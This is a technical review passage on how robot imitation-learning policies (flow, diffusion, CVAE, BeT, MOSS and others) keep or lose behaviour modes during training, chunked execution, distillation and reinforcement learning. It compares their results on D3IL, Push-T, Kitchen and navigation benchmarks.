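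Like FlowPolicy, VFP generates actions in a single step. With the plain flow loss, each expert would therefore return the average of the actions assigned to it, whatever the starting noise. VFP would resemble a set of regression policies with a learned rule for choosing among them. It can separate as many modes at one observation as it has experts, but would lose most of the variation within each. The optimal-transport (Sinkhorn) term in VFP's loss, which compares the policy's actions with demonstrated ones, may restore some of this variation.

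The experts improved performance by about 26% on D3IL and 32% on Kitchen compared with a single network of similar size that receives the latent directly. Gains on less varied benchmarks averaged about 5%. Too many experts made training unstable, probably because the policy could no longer assign them clear roles.

On D3IL's sorting task, VFP succeeded in 45% of rollouts, the diffusion policy in 30% and FlowPolicy in 14%. Zhai and colleagues also trained each policy on ten demonstrations for each of three real tasks, then ran it ten times per task. VFP succeeded 8, 3 and 4 times, the diffusion policy 6, 2 and 2, and FlowPolicy 0, 0 and 1. Ten runs per task are too few to separate VFP from the diffusion policy. VFP has a clearer advantage in speed, averaging 18.7 milliseconds per chunk compared with 87.7 for the diffusion policy.

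### Giving each mode its own starting noise

Ma and colleagues steer an ordinary flow policy by using the regions of its starting noise that already lead to different routes. For each route in the four-route task, they averaged the starting noise of the rollouts that took it. Centring the noise on the average for route 1 raised that route's share from 20% to 62%. The method was much less effective for routes 2 and 3, because their regions overlap with their neighbours'.

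MOSS (Mode-Oriented Source Shaping) creates clearer regions on purpose. It requires a mode label for each demonstration. At the points where the modes diverge, it calculates the average chunk of each mode, āₖ, and the mean of these averages, ā. The noise for mode k then comes from a Gaussian centred on

cₖ = α(āₖ − ā)

which is narrower than usual in the directions that distinguish the modes. A single flow network serves all the modes and never receives the label, so the starting noise has to carry the choice.

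In the steering example, the centres at a clear fork would be −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Only 0.6% of the draws for a left turn would then fall on the right-hand side of zero. Away from forks, separate regions would needlessly stop the modes from sharing what they have in common. A small network therefore estimates how strongly the modes differ at the current moment, based on

r = between / (between + β × within + δ)

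Here, "between" is the variance between the modes' future actions in similar training situations, "within" is the variance inside each mode, and β and δ are constants. When r is low, α shrinks towards zero and the separate Gaussians merge. On three simulated tasks, the policy followed requests 96–100% of the time with this adjustment, compared with 78–90% with fixed separation.

The guidance rate is the share of rollouts that succeed using the requested mode. The table shows it for the three real tasks, with 20 rollouts per requested mode. The comparison policy is a flow policy that receives the mode label as an ordinary input.

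| Task | MOSS, mode 1 | MOSS, mode 2 | Label as input, mode 1 | Label as input, mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Cups | 95% | 100% | 15% | 85% |
| Pick Veg | 80% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Open Drawer | 90% | 75% | 85% | 0% |

The policy that took the label as an input completely ignored some requests, although the two modes had about the same number of demonstrations. Amplifying the label's effect threefold only raised its two 0% scores to 20% and 25%. The gap between this policy and MOSS was much smaller in simulation, where both reached 100% on one task and MOSS did slightly worse on another.

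To test rare modes, Ma and colleagues trained MOSS on three simulated tasks, with 10 demonstrations of one mode and 90 of the other. When they requested the rare mode, MOSS reached a guidance rate of over 90%. It also learned the rare mode from fewer examples than an ordinary flow policy trained only on the 10 rare demonstrations, probably because the two modes share many movements.

These tests show that MOSS can reach each mode on request, but not that it chooses modes in the demonstrated proportions. At deployment, either a user or a random draw with chosen odds has to select the mode. The method also needs a fixed list of modes before training. However, it avoids the bias of batch matching because the robot draws its noise from the same regions as in training. A mismatch could still arise if the user requests a mode that the demonstrators never used at that observation.

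### Remedies without mode labels

Source-Lifted Flow Matching also gives the modes separate starting points, but it learns the groups from the data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues fit a small Gaussian mixture to the actions at each observation, and each component becomes a code that the robot can sample or a user can select. The flow runs in a space with extra coordinates. Paths for different codes start at different points in these coordinates and all end at zero, where the robot reads off the action. The extra coordinates therefore separate paths that cross in the action coordinates.

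This also eases the smoothness limit. In the paper's Kitchen experiments, the scale of the extra coordinates is mostly 10, which puts the starting points of two codes about 14 apart. The action can then change from −1 to +1 between the two codes with an average slope of only about 0.14. The robot draws one code or the other, so it never starts from the points in between.

On D3IL's obstacle task, the method succeeded in 82.5% of rollouts, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary flow policy. The difference in control over the route was larger. When the researchers replayed a rollout up to a fork and then changed only the code, both versions succeeded by different routes in 57.8% of pairs, compared with 28.6% when they redrew the ordinary policy's noise. Two methods that used the same action groups for the whole dataset succeeded in only 22.5% and 33.5% of ordinary rollouts, which suggests that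 the groups have to depend on the observation.

To keep every code trained, the method gives each one a minimum weight on every demonstration, which can distort the proportions of the modes. Suppose one mode makes up 10% of the demonstrations, each of two codes identifies one mode perfectly, and a quarter of each demonstration's training weight is split evenly between the codes. An ideal flow would then produce the rare mode in 44% of samples using the rare code and 1.6% of samples using the common code. If the robot chooses the rare code 10% of the time, the rare mode appears in only about 5.8% of rollouts. A smaller minimum weight would reduce this loss but leave rare codes with less training.

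In *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning*, Al-Jarrah, Mei and colleagues (2026) replace Gaussian noise with chunks drawn at random from the demonstrations, so the policy transforms a real movement into one that suits the current observation. They draw the starting chunk independently of the observation in both training and deployment, which avoids the bias of matching. In preliminary tests, performance was markedly worse when the policy started from its own previous chunk, which depends on earlier observations. The researchers compare task scores and the computation required, but not mode proportions, so it is unknown whether realistic starting chunks help to preserve modes.

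### Why other flow policies kept every mode

Ordinary flow policies don't always collapse. Datres and colleagues' flow policy gave every mode a probability above 1% on three of the four navigation tasks, and did so for 15 of the 16 corridors on the fourth. Several differences from Zhang and colleagues' experiments could explain this.

A shortage of demonstrations seems unlikely to be the cause. Zhang and colleagues' policies collapsed on a Push-T observation with at least 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the navigation policies kept their modes on 16-mode tasks with only about 62 demonstrations per route. The type of input doesn't explain the collapse either. Zhang and colleagues' policies collapsed with object positions, camera images and point clouds (sets of measured 3D points), whereas the navigation policies kept their modes with camera images.

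Repeated replanning can't be the main cause of mode collapse, although it could turn a slight preference into a strong one because the policy draws new noise for each chunk. The Push-T policies had already collapsed when the researchers sampled many chunks from one fixed observation. Ma and colleagues' four-route policy kept all its routes even though it replanned after every eight actions.

Chunk length may matter more. If two modes differ by the same amount in each of n numbers, the distance between them grows with √n. In the steering example, the modes begin to separate at a noise level of about 1. If they differed by as much in each of 60 numbers, they would begin to separate at about 7.7, and the network would have a wider range of noise levels in which to learn the difference. The navigation chunks contain the whole route, whereas a Push-T chunk covers only a short part of the movement.

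The share of training examples that involve a choice may matter too. In the navigation tasks, every observation comes before the fork. In Push-T, the direction is settled soon after the start. Demonstrations in the standard Push-T dataset have about 125 recorded moments each. If Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations are similar and the direction is clear after ten moments, only 8% of the examples train the network to separate the modes. Ma and colleagues' navigation task fits this explanation, because the wall with the four openings seems to stand almost halfway to the goal, so the choice may stay open for much longer than in Push-T.

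No one has directly tested either explanation. One test would be to retrain the Push-T policies with random pairing but include the opening moments of each demonstration ten times as often. If the policies then produced both directions, the small share of ambiguous examples would be an important part of the cause. Varying the chunk length on the same data would test the other explanation.

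## Can execution, distillation or reinforcement learning lose modes that training kept?

A robot can fail when it has two valid options, even if its policy has learned both. The policy generates new action chunks as the robot moves, and consecutive chunks may follow different options. Engineers also often modify a cloned policy by sampling with less noise, compressing it into a faster network or training it further on rewards, and each of these changes can hide or remove modes.

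### Switching sides between chunks

Diffusion and flow policies normally draw new noise for every chunk. *SEAM* (2026) points out that two consecutive chunks can therefore follow incompatible modes even if the observation has hardly changed. Each chunk is valid by itself, but the robot executes part of each.

Suppose a robot must be at least 30 cm to one side when it reaches an obstacle, and it has time for four chunks that each move it 10 cm sideways. If each chunk independently goes left or right with equal probability, all four go the same way in 12.5% of runs, and the robot hits the obstacle in the rest.

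Real policies usually do much better, because the first step to the left changes the observation, and most demonstrations from the new position continue left. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) measured the switching rate on D3IL's obstacle task. With independent noise for each chunk, a diffusion policy switched modes in 3.97% of the consecutive chunk pairs that could be classified. Even at that rate, if switches were independent, about 56% of runs with 20 such pairs would contain at least one switch. Linking the noise of successive chunks lowered the rate to 3.17% and raised success from 73.1% to 79.0%. The policy still used several routes.

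As with BeT, a short history of observations helps a policy keep to the option it has started. *IntentVLA* (2026) adds recent camera images to the policy's input, which makes consecutive chunks agree more often. The policy can still choose different options in different runs.

### Averaging overlapping chunks

ACT can predict a new chunk at every time step, so several chunks contain an action for the same moment. Temporal ensembling executes a weighted average of these actions. *BAKU* (2024), a robot policy that uses the same technique, gives the weights as

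wᵢ = exp(−m × i)

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m is a constant. In the steering example, suppose one chunk goes left and the next, predicted one step later, goes right. With m = 0.01, their weights are 1 and 0.99.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chunk | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Newer chunk | | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Executed action | −1 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | +1 |

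For three steps, the robot steers almost straight at the obstacle, although neither chunk alone would steer it there. Weighting the older chunk more heavily, with m = 1, gives a steering command of −0.46, which is still far from a normal left turn.

ACT is less exposed to this problem than policies that sample, because with its latent fixed at zero, its overlapping chunks can conflict only if the observation changes. When overlapping chunks share a mode, averaging them smooths out small errors. *BAKU* found averaging important for precise, smooth motion.

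Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, tested a similar average on diffusion policies in seven simulated tasks. Averaging helped on several but reduced performance on two, and they suspect that it sometimes combined chunks with different strategies. *ChunkFlow* (2026) found that overlapping chunks by two actions, without retraining, made motion slightly smoother, but overlaps of four or eight actions reduced both smoothness and success.

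### Keeping consecutive chunks consistent

Bidirectional Decoding (BID) selects a chunk instead of averaging several. At each decision, the policy samples 16 candidates, and BID scores each one by its distance from the previously chosen chunk:

backward loss = Σ ρ^τ |new action at step τ − old action at step τ|

The sum covers the steps that the two chunks share, and ρ makes later steps count less. If the previous chunk went left and half of all samples go left, the chance that none of the 16 candidates goes left is 1 in 65,536. That chance rises to 19% if only 10% of samples go left, so a rare mode is harder to continue.

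A second score prevents BID from following an outdated plan too closely. It favours candidates that resemble other samples from the trained policy and differ from those of an early, poorly trained version. BID improved performance on the seven simulated tasks by 32% over ordinary sampling with replanning after every action. Adding the average raised the gain to 46%, perhaps because the selected chunks more often shared a mode.

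Liu and colleagues also applied BID to VQ-BeT on Push-T, with random disturbances to the robot's actions. The table gives success rates.

| Execution method | No disturbance | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the chunk without replanning | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Replan after every action | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Replan after every action, with BID | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without disturbances, constant replanning lowered performance by 15 points, and BID recovered about a third of the loss. With disturbances, replanning was clearly better, because a robot that follows an old chunk can't correct its course. BID roughly doubled the time per decision, from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

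Other methods build the previous chunk into the generation process. Real-Time Chunking, from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), freezes the actions the robot will execute while the policy computes the next chunk. The policy then generates the rest of the chunk to match those actions, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that this adds delay and moves the adaptation into training.

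*Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (2025) samples the first chunk normally, which selects a mode, and then starts each new prediction from the previous one. *WarmPrior* (2026) trains a flow policy with its starting noise centred on the previous chunk. A small spread, σ, in this noise keeps the robot in its current mode, but if σ is too small, the robot could stay on a route that has just become blocked. Increasing σ allows the policy to sample other modes.

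### What longer commitment costs

The simplest way to avoid switching is to execute more of each chunk before replanning. Datres and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance, and the table shows their results for policies trained on chunks of 30 actions. The Push-T score is the final overlap with the target, and the Kitchen score is the number of completed tasks out of four.

| Actions executed before replanning | Push-T: regression | Push-T: flow | Kitchen: regression | Kitchen: flow |
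|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.701 | 3.00 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 2.96 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.662 | 0.774 | 2.83 | 1.98 |
| 30 | 0.326 | 0.615 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Executing all 30 actions was much worse than replanning earlier, because errors build up while the robot ignores new observations. On Push-T, executing five actions was better than executing two, but this is weak evidence that commitment prevents mode switching. The regression policy gained as much as the flow policy (0.11), although it doesn't randomly choose a mode each time it replans. These datasets also have little more than one mode per observation, so the experiment mainly measures the harm from commitment, not its benefit when several modes are available.

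Training on long chunks also lowered performance. On Push-T, a flow policy trained on chunks of 10 actions scored 0.825, compared with 0.701 for one trained on chunks of 30, when both executed only two actions at a time. The best results usually came from training on chunks of about 10 actions and executing two to five at a time.

### Sampling with little or no noise

If a policy's sampler is deterministic and always starts from the same noise, it returns the same action chunk every time it receives the same observation. The network may still represent the other modes, but the robot never uses them. Drawing new starting noise for each chunk would make those modes available again.

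Reducing the noise can have a similar effect. Suppose a policy turns right when its starting noise z is above 0.5 and left otherwise. It turns right in 31% of draws when z has a standard deviation of 1, but in fewer than one in a million when the standard deviation is 0.1.

If the switch is at zero instead, reducing the noise preserves both modes but puts more draws in the transition between them, which makes mode averaging worse. In the earlier example with a slope of 20, the share of draws in the transition rises from 4% to 38% when the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.1.

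In *Consistency Policy*, Prasad, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested low-variance starting noise on robomimic's Square task. The lower variance raised the success rate from 90% to 92% with one generation step and from 91% to 96% with three. They note that the usual, larger variance helps a policy express several modes. Measuring only success can therefore hide a loss of modes caused by low noise.

The choice of sampler can change how many modes a diffusion policy uses. *Hybrid Consistency Policy* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared two samplers on policies with the same architecture and training procedure. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 80 steps, the policies used two modes on simulated Push-T and six on the obstacle task. With a deterministic 50-step sampler, they used only one mode on each task but succeeded more often (74% versus 69% on Push-T, and 100% versus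 89% on the obstacle task).

Deterministic sampling doesn't have to cause this loss. In theory, both samplers produce the same distribution if the network is accurate, and Datres and colleagues' deterministic diffusion policy reached 95–100% of the modes on their navigation tasks. The results for the policy that used one mode in all 100 runs suggest that its starting noise was fixed or had very little influence.

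### Distilling many steps into one

Distillation trains a fast network, the student, to reproduce the output of a slow one, the teacher. A one-step policy trained directly on the flow loss returns the mean of the demonstrations. A student can avoid this because a deterministic teacher gives it a single target for each noise value. For example, if the teacher maps z = 0.5 to a right turn and z = −0.5 to a left turn, the student can learn both turns without averaging them.

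Consistency Policy trains its student on pairs of neighbouring points along the teacher's path from noise to action. Both points should lead to the same final action, so the loss penalises any difference between the student's two predictions. A second loss compares the student's prediction with the demonstrated action. At the highest noise level, the prediction that minimises this second loss is again the mean, which could pull the student towards averaging.

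In simulation, the student took 1 millisecond per chunk, compared with 110 for the 100-step diffusion policy. The student scored 0.82 on Push-T, compared with 0.87 for the diffusion policy. However, Prasad and colleagues observed that the student favoured one side of the block on Push-T, though they give no figure.

Prasad and colleagues' teacher also favoured one side, so distillation can't be the whole cause. They suspect that the teacher's deterministic sampling caused this bias. The teacher may also have lost a mode during training, since Zhang and colleagues' ordinary diffusion policies nearly always favoured one direction on the same task.

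According to *One-Step Flow Policy* (2026), consistency distillation often averages modes, which makes actions imprecise, while score distillation, which uses the gradient of reverse KL, tends to concentrate on one mode. Consistency Policy's preference for one side doesn't quite fit this pattern, perhaps because its teacher already had the same preference.

Hybrid Consistency Policy (HCP) keeps the random part of sampling and distils only the rest. It takes 25 of the teacher's 80 noisy steps, and then the student jumps straight to the final action. The method sets the time of the jump by sampling many partly denoised actions and fitting a Gaussian mixture to them. The jump happens once the modes are clearly separate, little noise remains and the distribution is changing quickly. By then, each sample should already belong to one mode. The table gives results from 100 simulated runs per task.

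| Policy | Push-T: success | Push-T: entropy | Obstacles: success | Obstacles: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 80 noisy steps | 69% | 0.99 bits | 89% | 2.52 bits |
| 5 noisy steps, then jump | 59% | 0.47 bits | 86% | 0 bits |
| HCP: 25 noisy steps, then jump | 64% | 0.92 bits | 87% | 2.08 bits |

Jumping too early lost most of the variety, while HCP kept most of it. Its success rate was still lower than the deterministic sampler's on both simulated tasks, although the paper's text describes HCP as more accurate.

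On a real robot, HCP cut the time per chunk from 0.54 to 0.17 seconds. Its entropy matched or slightly exceeded the teacher's on three tasks with several modes. Its success rate equalled the teacher's on two of them. On Push-T it was 55%, compared with the teacher's 70%, a difference of only three runs out of 20.

### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Reinforcement learning improves a cloned policy through practice, using a reward such as task success. Unlike cloning, it doesn't penalise a policy for leaving out something the demonstrators did. If a policy goes left with probability p, and the average returns are R_left and R_right, its expected return is

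p × R_left + (1 − p) × R_right

If going left succeeds 95% of the time and going right 90%, the expected return is highest when the policy always goes left (p = 1). Even a small difference therefore favours dropping the right-hand mode completely. If the returns are equal, random differences between practice runs can still make the policy drift towards one mode.

A common safeguard is to penalise the new policy's divergence from the cloned policy, KL(new ‖ cloned). With a penalty weight w, the best policy multiplies the cloned policy's odds of going left by exp((R_left − R_right) / w). Starting from an even split, the best policy in this example goes left 52% of the time at w = 0.5, 73% at w = 0.05 and 99% at w = 0.01. The penalty is weak protection because completely dropping one of two equal modes adds only 0.69 nats to the divergence.

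*Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) describes two main ways to apply reinforcement learning to generative policies. Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO) updates the diffusion policy itself, so it can erase a mode from the network. Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning (DSRL) freezes the policy and trains a second network to choose the policy's starting noise. The second network can stop choosing noise that leads to a mode, but the mode returns if engineers switch the steering off.

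Zhang, Sun and Xiu's method steers both the starting noise and the frozen network's internal features. On six simulated tasks, it shortened the average run by 15–25% compared with DSRL. Shorter runs could result from better movements within a mode or from abandoning slower modes.

The method's training loss rewards varied starting noise, but this doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. If half of the noise space makes the robot go left, the steering network can vary its noise within that half and the robot will still go left every time. Restricting evenly spread noise to that half lowers its entropy by only 0.69 nats, however many dimensions the noise has.

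Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient (2024), as Zhang and colleagues describe it, explicitly discovers behaviour modes and takes them into account during online training. Training can then improve each mode separately, so a route that succeeds 95% of the time need not displace one that succeeds 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning is meant to drop a mode that is slower, riskier or a demonstrator's bad habit if the better option will always be available. Losing that mode is a fault if the robot will need it later. Suppose the left route is blocked in 10% of real scenes but was always open during practice. A policy that always goes left would succeed in 85.5% of runs, compared with 94.5% for one that goes right only when the left is blocked.

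Keeping an even split would achieve less, about 88%, because the policy would still go left in half of the blocked scenes. It would be better to include blocked routes during reinforcement learning, which would encourage the policy to keep the right-hand mode and learn when to use it.

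## Which designs keep the most modes when tested on the same tasks?

Teams usually test their own policies on tasks they chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. Datres and colleagues trained eight policies on their four navigation tasks, with the same demonstrations and the same kind of image encoder. The table gives success rate, mode coverage and mode entropy (as a share of its maximum), in that order. All are percentages averaged over three training runs.

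| Policy | Circle (2 modes) | Sequential (4 modes) | Radial (16 modes) | Corridor (16 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CVAE, β = 0.01 | 96 / 100 / 99 | 94 / 100 / 99 | 48 / 100 / 95 | 47 / 94 / 92 |
| MMD matching | 92 / 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 / 99 | 34 / 100 / 98 | 40 / 98 / 94 |
| Sinkhorn matching | 88 / 100 / 98 | 93 / 100 / 99 | 47 / 100 / 96 | 43 / 99 / 95 |
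| Latent with flow prior | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 / 99 | 46 / 99 / 96 | 48 / 99 / 96 |
| Discrete codes | 57 / 60 / 59 | 67 / 67 / 67 | 52 / 99 / 95 | 52 / 94 / 93 |
| Flow | 94 / 100 / 99 | 91 / 100 / 97 | 49 / 99 / 96 | 44 / 98 / 96 |
| Diffusion | 100 / 100 / 99 | 89 / 100 / 94 | 44 / 97 / 93 | 41 / 95 / 93 |

The regression policy failed in every rollout. It plans the whole path from one image, and the layout never changes, so it produces nearly the same averaged path each time and cannot drift to one side.

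Six of the other seven policies reached at least 94% of the modes on every task. The exception was the discrete-code policy, which was unstable on the two easier tasks. None of the six was clearly best. The flow prior had the highest average success rate (72.5%), but the ordinary CVAE, the oldest of these latent designs, reached 71% with a suitable β.

Differences of a few points mean little here because each figure comes from only three training runs, although the 3,000 rollouts behind each figure keep random error from the rollouts small. The paper separately describes a flow policy that succeeded in 99% of rollouts on Sequential, compared with the average of 91% in the table.

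On the 16-mode tasks, every policy other than regression succeeded in only 34–52% of rollouts, despite nearly full coverage. Coverage is a lenient measure because a mode that accounts for successful runs in only 1% of rollouts, instead of an even share of 6.25%, still counts as covered in 87% of evaluations with 200 rollouts. Entropy can also be high for a policy that crashes half the time, because it ignores failed rollouts here. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends measuring success separately for each strategy. On Corridor, this could show whether the failures are concentrated in a few routes.

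The comparison also gives the latent policies some advantage because their settings were based on the number of modes in each task, which nobody knows for ordinary robot data. Datres and colleagues used 1, 2 or 4 latent dimensions for tasks with 2, 4 or 16 modes, and gave each codebook as many entries as there were modes. The flow and diffusion policies use a different type of transformer from the others, so part of any gap may come from the network rather than how it represents modes.

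### Grasping tissue on either side of a sensitive spot

Datres and colleagues tested six of the designs on their tissue-grasping task, with 20 attempts each. The sensitive spot between the two safe sides represented a tumour or other tissue that the robot must not grasp. The policies received only the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open, with no camera image.

| Policy | Successes | Attempts that hit the sensitive spot | Entropy | Split between the sides |
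|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 | none |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | 1.00 bits | 10–10 |
| CVAE, learned prior | 17 | 2 | 0.88 bits | 14–6 |
| Sinkhorn, learned prior | 17 | 2 | 0 | one side only |
| Latent with flow prior | 16 | 0 | 0.76 bits | 14–4 |
| MMD, learned prior | 13 | 3 | 0.98 bits | 11–8 |

The last column gives the splits that fit the published entropies. Two add up to less than 20, presumably because some attempts didn't clearly belong to either side.

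The regression policy aimed between the two sides every time, although it replanned after every two actions and could have drifted to one side. Fujita and colleagues' regression policy usually drifted to one side, perhaps because its memory of earlier observations helped it stay there.

Because both sides were always free, dropping a mode was far safer than averaging the two. The Sinkhorn policy, which used only one side, succeeded 17 times, as often as the CVAE that used both. The regression policy, which averaged the two sides, never succeeded, and the difference between 17 successes and none is much too large to be chance.

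Twenty attempts per policy are too few to rank the other five. A policy that succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. If the flow policy and the CVAE were equally good, a gap at least as large as 19 versus 17 would still occur about 60% of the time. The largest gap among the five, 19 versus 13, is weak evidence of a real difference after correcting for the ten possible pairs. The Sinkhorn policy's entropy of zero is also uncertain, because a policy that chose the other side 14% of the time would have a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 attempts.

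### The D3IL benchmark

Jia and colleagues released D3IL in 2024 because few robot datasets combined human demonstrations with behaviours that researchers could count. They trained 11 policies six times each and tuned all of them with an automatic search. The table shows success rates and entropies (from 0 to 1) for six of these policies when they received object positions as input. Avoiding is the obstacle task with 24 routes, and Pushing is the two-block task with four behaviours. In Aligning, the robot pushes a hollow box into position from the inside or the outside.

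| Policy | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, transformer | 83% / 0 | 83% / 0 | 86% / 0 |
| CVAE modelled on ACT | 85% / 0.22 | 89% / 0.03 | 95% / 0.07 |
| BeT | 75% / 0.84 | 65% / 0.54 | 72% / 0.79 |
| Implicit policy | 76% / 0.85 | 64% / 0.30 | 57% / 0.82 |
| Diffusion, single actions | 93% / 0.90 | 84% / 0.66 | 85% / 0.86 |
| Diffusion, chunks | 90% / 0.86 | 85% / 0.75 | 92% / 0.86 |

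The diffusion policies combined high success with varied behaviour. BeT kept many modes but succeeded less often than regression. The CVAE had the highest success rate on Aligning and Pushing, but it behaved almost the same way every time from a given start.

Regression behaved differently on Avoiding than on the navigation tasks. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 41 points between training runs, which is what five runs that always succeed and one that always fails would produce. In most runs, then, the regression policy safely followed one of the 24 routes and dropped the rest. It predicts a new action at every step, so a small drift to one side can determine which route it takes.

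The entropies on Aligning are better than they look, because Jia and colleagues ran each policy only eight times from each starting position. Even a policy that was equally likely to choose each mode would often split eight runs unevenly, so it would score only about 0.90 on average. The chunked diffusion policy's 0.75 is therefore a fairly good result.

Jia and colleagues also varied a few settings on Aligning. More diffusion steps made behaviour more varied without changing success much, which fits the theory that extra steps allow sharper transitions between modes. Changing the CVAE's KL weight had no consistent effect on success or entropy. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp threshold that Datres and colleagues found, unless all the tested weights were on the same side of it. Training on a quarter of the data lowered the chunked diffusion policy's entropy only from 0.75 to 0.66,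 and its success rate from 85% to 73%.

### Later results on D3IL

Policies from 2026 have reached higher success rates on Avoiding, but a high success rate doesn't show that a policy has kept several modes. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture policy, CTP, that outputs several complete chunks in one pass. It succeeded in 100% of rollouts on Avoiding, 80% on Aligning and 84% on the two-block version of D3IL's sorting task. Jia and colleagues' chunked diffusion policy did slightly better on the last two, with 85% and 88%. CTP always executes its highest-scoring chunk instead of sampling one, so it could succeed every time on Avoiding by repeating a single route from the fixed starting position.

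*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports that its method, MIMIC, had higher success and higher entropy than a diffusion policy on four D3IL tasks. MIMIC was tested in two versions, one with the settings that gave the highest success and one with those that gave the highest entropy. If the best figures in a comparison come from different versions, a single policy may not have achieved both. The paper also notes that the diffusion policy's entropy was competitive on the third block of a stacking task, perhaps because the policy was acting randomly by then.

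D3IL's demonstrations are balanced across behaviours, so a policy that matches their proportions also has maximum entropy. This is no longer true when one behaviour is rarer. If demonstrators go left 90% of the time and right otherwise, their entropy is 0.47 bits, while a policy with the maximum entropy of 1 bit goes left only half the time. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) therefore adds unbalanced versions of the datasets to test whether policies reproduce how often each behaviour occurs.

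### High entropy from a deterministic policy

The Kitchen results show that entropy can be misleading when the starting position isn't fixed. Datres and colleagues ran each policy 600 times from varying starting positions and calculated the entropy of the order in which it completed the household tasks. The regression policy has no randomness, yet it scored 3.43 bits, as much as an even choice among about 11 orders. The flow policy scored 3.08 bits, and only a CVAE with a learned prior scored higher than regression, at 3.76.

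The entropy over all starts combines two quantities:

pooled entropy = average entropy from a fixed start + information that the start gives about the behaviour

For the regression policy, the whole 3.43 bits must come from the second term, apart from any randomness in the simulator.

The pooled figure is still useful as an upper limit, because the second term can't be negative. If a policy's pooled entropy is close to zero, it behaves the same way almost every time. High values, such as those reported for VQ-BeT and its competitors on Kitchen, are ambiguous.

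Running each start many times solves this. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) uses 32 runs per scene and weights every scene equally. It notes that an observed entropy of zero doesn't rule out rare alternatives. Equal entropies also don't prove that choices are distributed the same way, since an 80–20 split and a 20–80 split have the same entropy.

### Checkpoints, networks and tuning

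Stopping training at a different point can reverse a result. In a task with two blocks to push, Datres and colleagues' flow policy reached 1.61 of 2 goals after 200 epochs, with a pooled entropy of 0.99 bits. After 1,000 epochs, it reached 0.47 goals with an entropy of zero. Testing only the final checkpoint would suggest that the flow policy had lost a mode, although the best checkpoint shows no sign of this. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest success rate can also hide missing modes, because Zhang and colleagues found policies that succeeded every time but lacked some of the demonstrated modes.

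The action format also affects how many modes a policy keeps. Jia and colleagues normally had their policies output velocities. When they switched to target positions, the entropy of one diffusion policy on Pushing fell from 0.87 to 0, and that of the chunked diffusion policy fell from 0.86 to 0.48. The network type had a large effect on success. On Pushing, diffusion succeeded in 57% of rollouts with a simple network that receives only the current observation, and in 85% with a transformer that receives a short history. Both versions had high entropy, so lost modes don't explain most of this gap.

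The same type of policy can score very differently in two papers. On the Avoiding task, Jia and colleagues' chunked diffusion policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* reports 73% for a baseline of the same type, perhaps because of how it replanned. That 17-point difference is almost three times the improvement from the second paper's own method.

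Wu and colleagues measured how much conditions matter by retesting published methods on Push-T under one protocol.

| Method | Published score | Score in the shared test |
|---|---|---|
| IMLE Policy | 0.54–0.59 | 0.89 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.91–0.95 | 0.88 |
| Implicit policy | 0.84–0.90 | 0.83 |
| BeT | 0.70–0.79 | 0.78 |
| Liquid-MDN, a mixture policy | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CTP | – | 0.91 |

Liquid-MDN scores far higher than IMLE Policy in the published results but lower in the shared test. Even a shared test doesn't remove every difference, because Wu and colleagues developed CTP and may well have put more effort into tuning it than the other methods.

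### Speed under the same conditions

Datres and colleagues timed seven policies on the same hardware across five simulated tasks. The table shows how many chunks each can generate per second.

| Policy | Chunks per second |
|---|---|
| Regression | 33.8 |
| CVAE, fixed prior | 31.7 |
| CVAE, learned prior | 29.6 |
| MMD, learned prior | 29.0 |
| Sinkhorn, learned prior | 23.5 |
| Latent with flow prior | 14.2 |
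| Flow | 5.9 |

A latent variable adds little delay, because the robot only has to draw a code and decode it once. The small differences between the fast policies are probably measurement noise, since the MMD and Sinkhorn policies, for example, differ mainly in their training loss and should run at about the same speed. The flow policy needs ten passes through its network and took roughly 150–220 milliseconds per chunk. The flow prior also takes ten steps, but it was more than twice as fast because it works on a short code instead of a whole chunk.

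Jia and colleagues' timings show a similar pattern. With object positions as input, the transformer regression policy took 1.8 milliseconds per action, BeT 2.0, the implicit policy 22 and single-action diffusion 31. BeT therefore offers several modes while running almost as fast as the regression policy, although it succeeded less often than diffusion.

Diffusion policies are slow mainly because they need many network passes. *CoRDE* (2026) timed one diffusion policy on Pushing with different numbers of passes. The policy took 2.5 milliseconds with one pass, 9.7 with eight and 55.6 with the usual 64. Two policies distilled from diffusion into a set of expert networks took 2.2 and 2.6 milliseconds.

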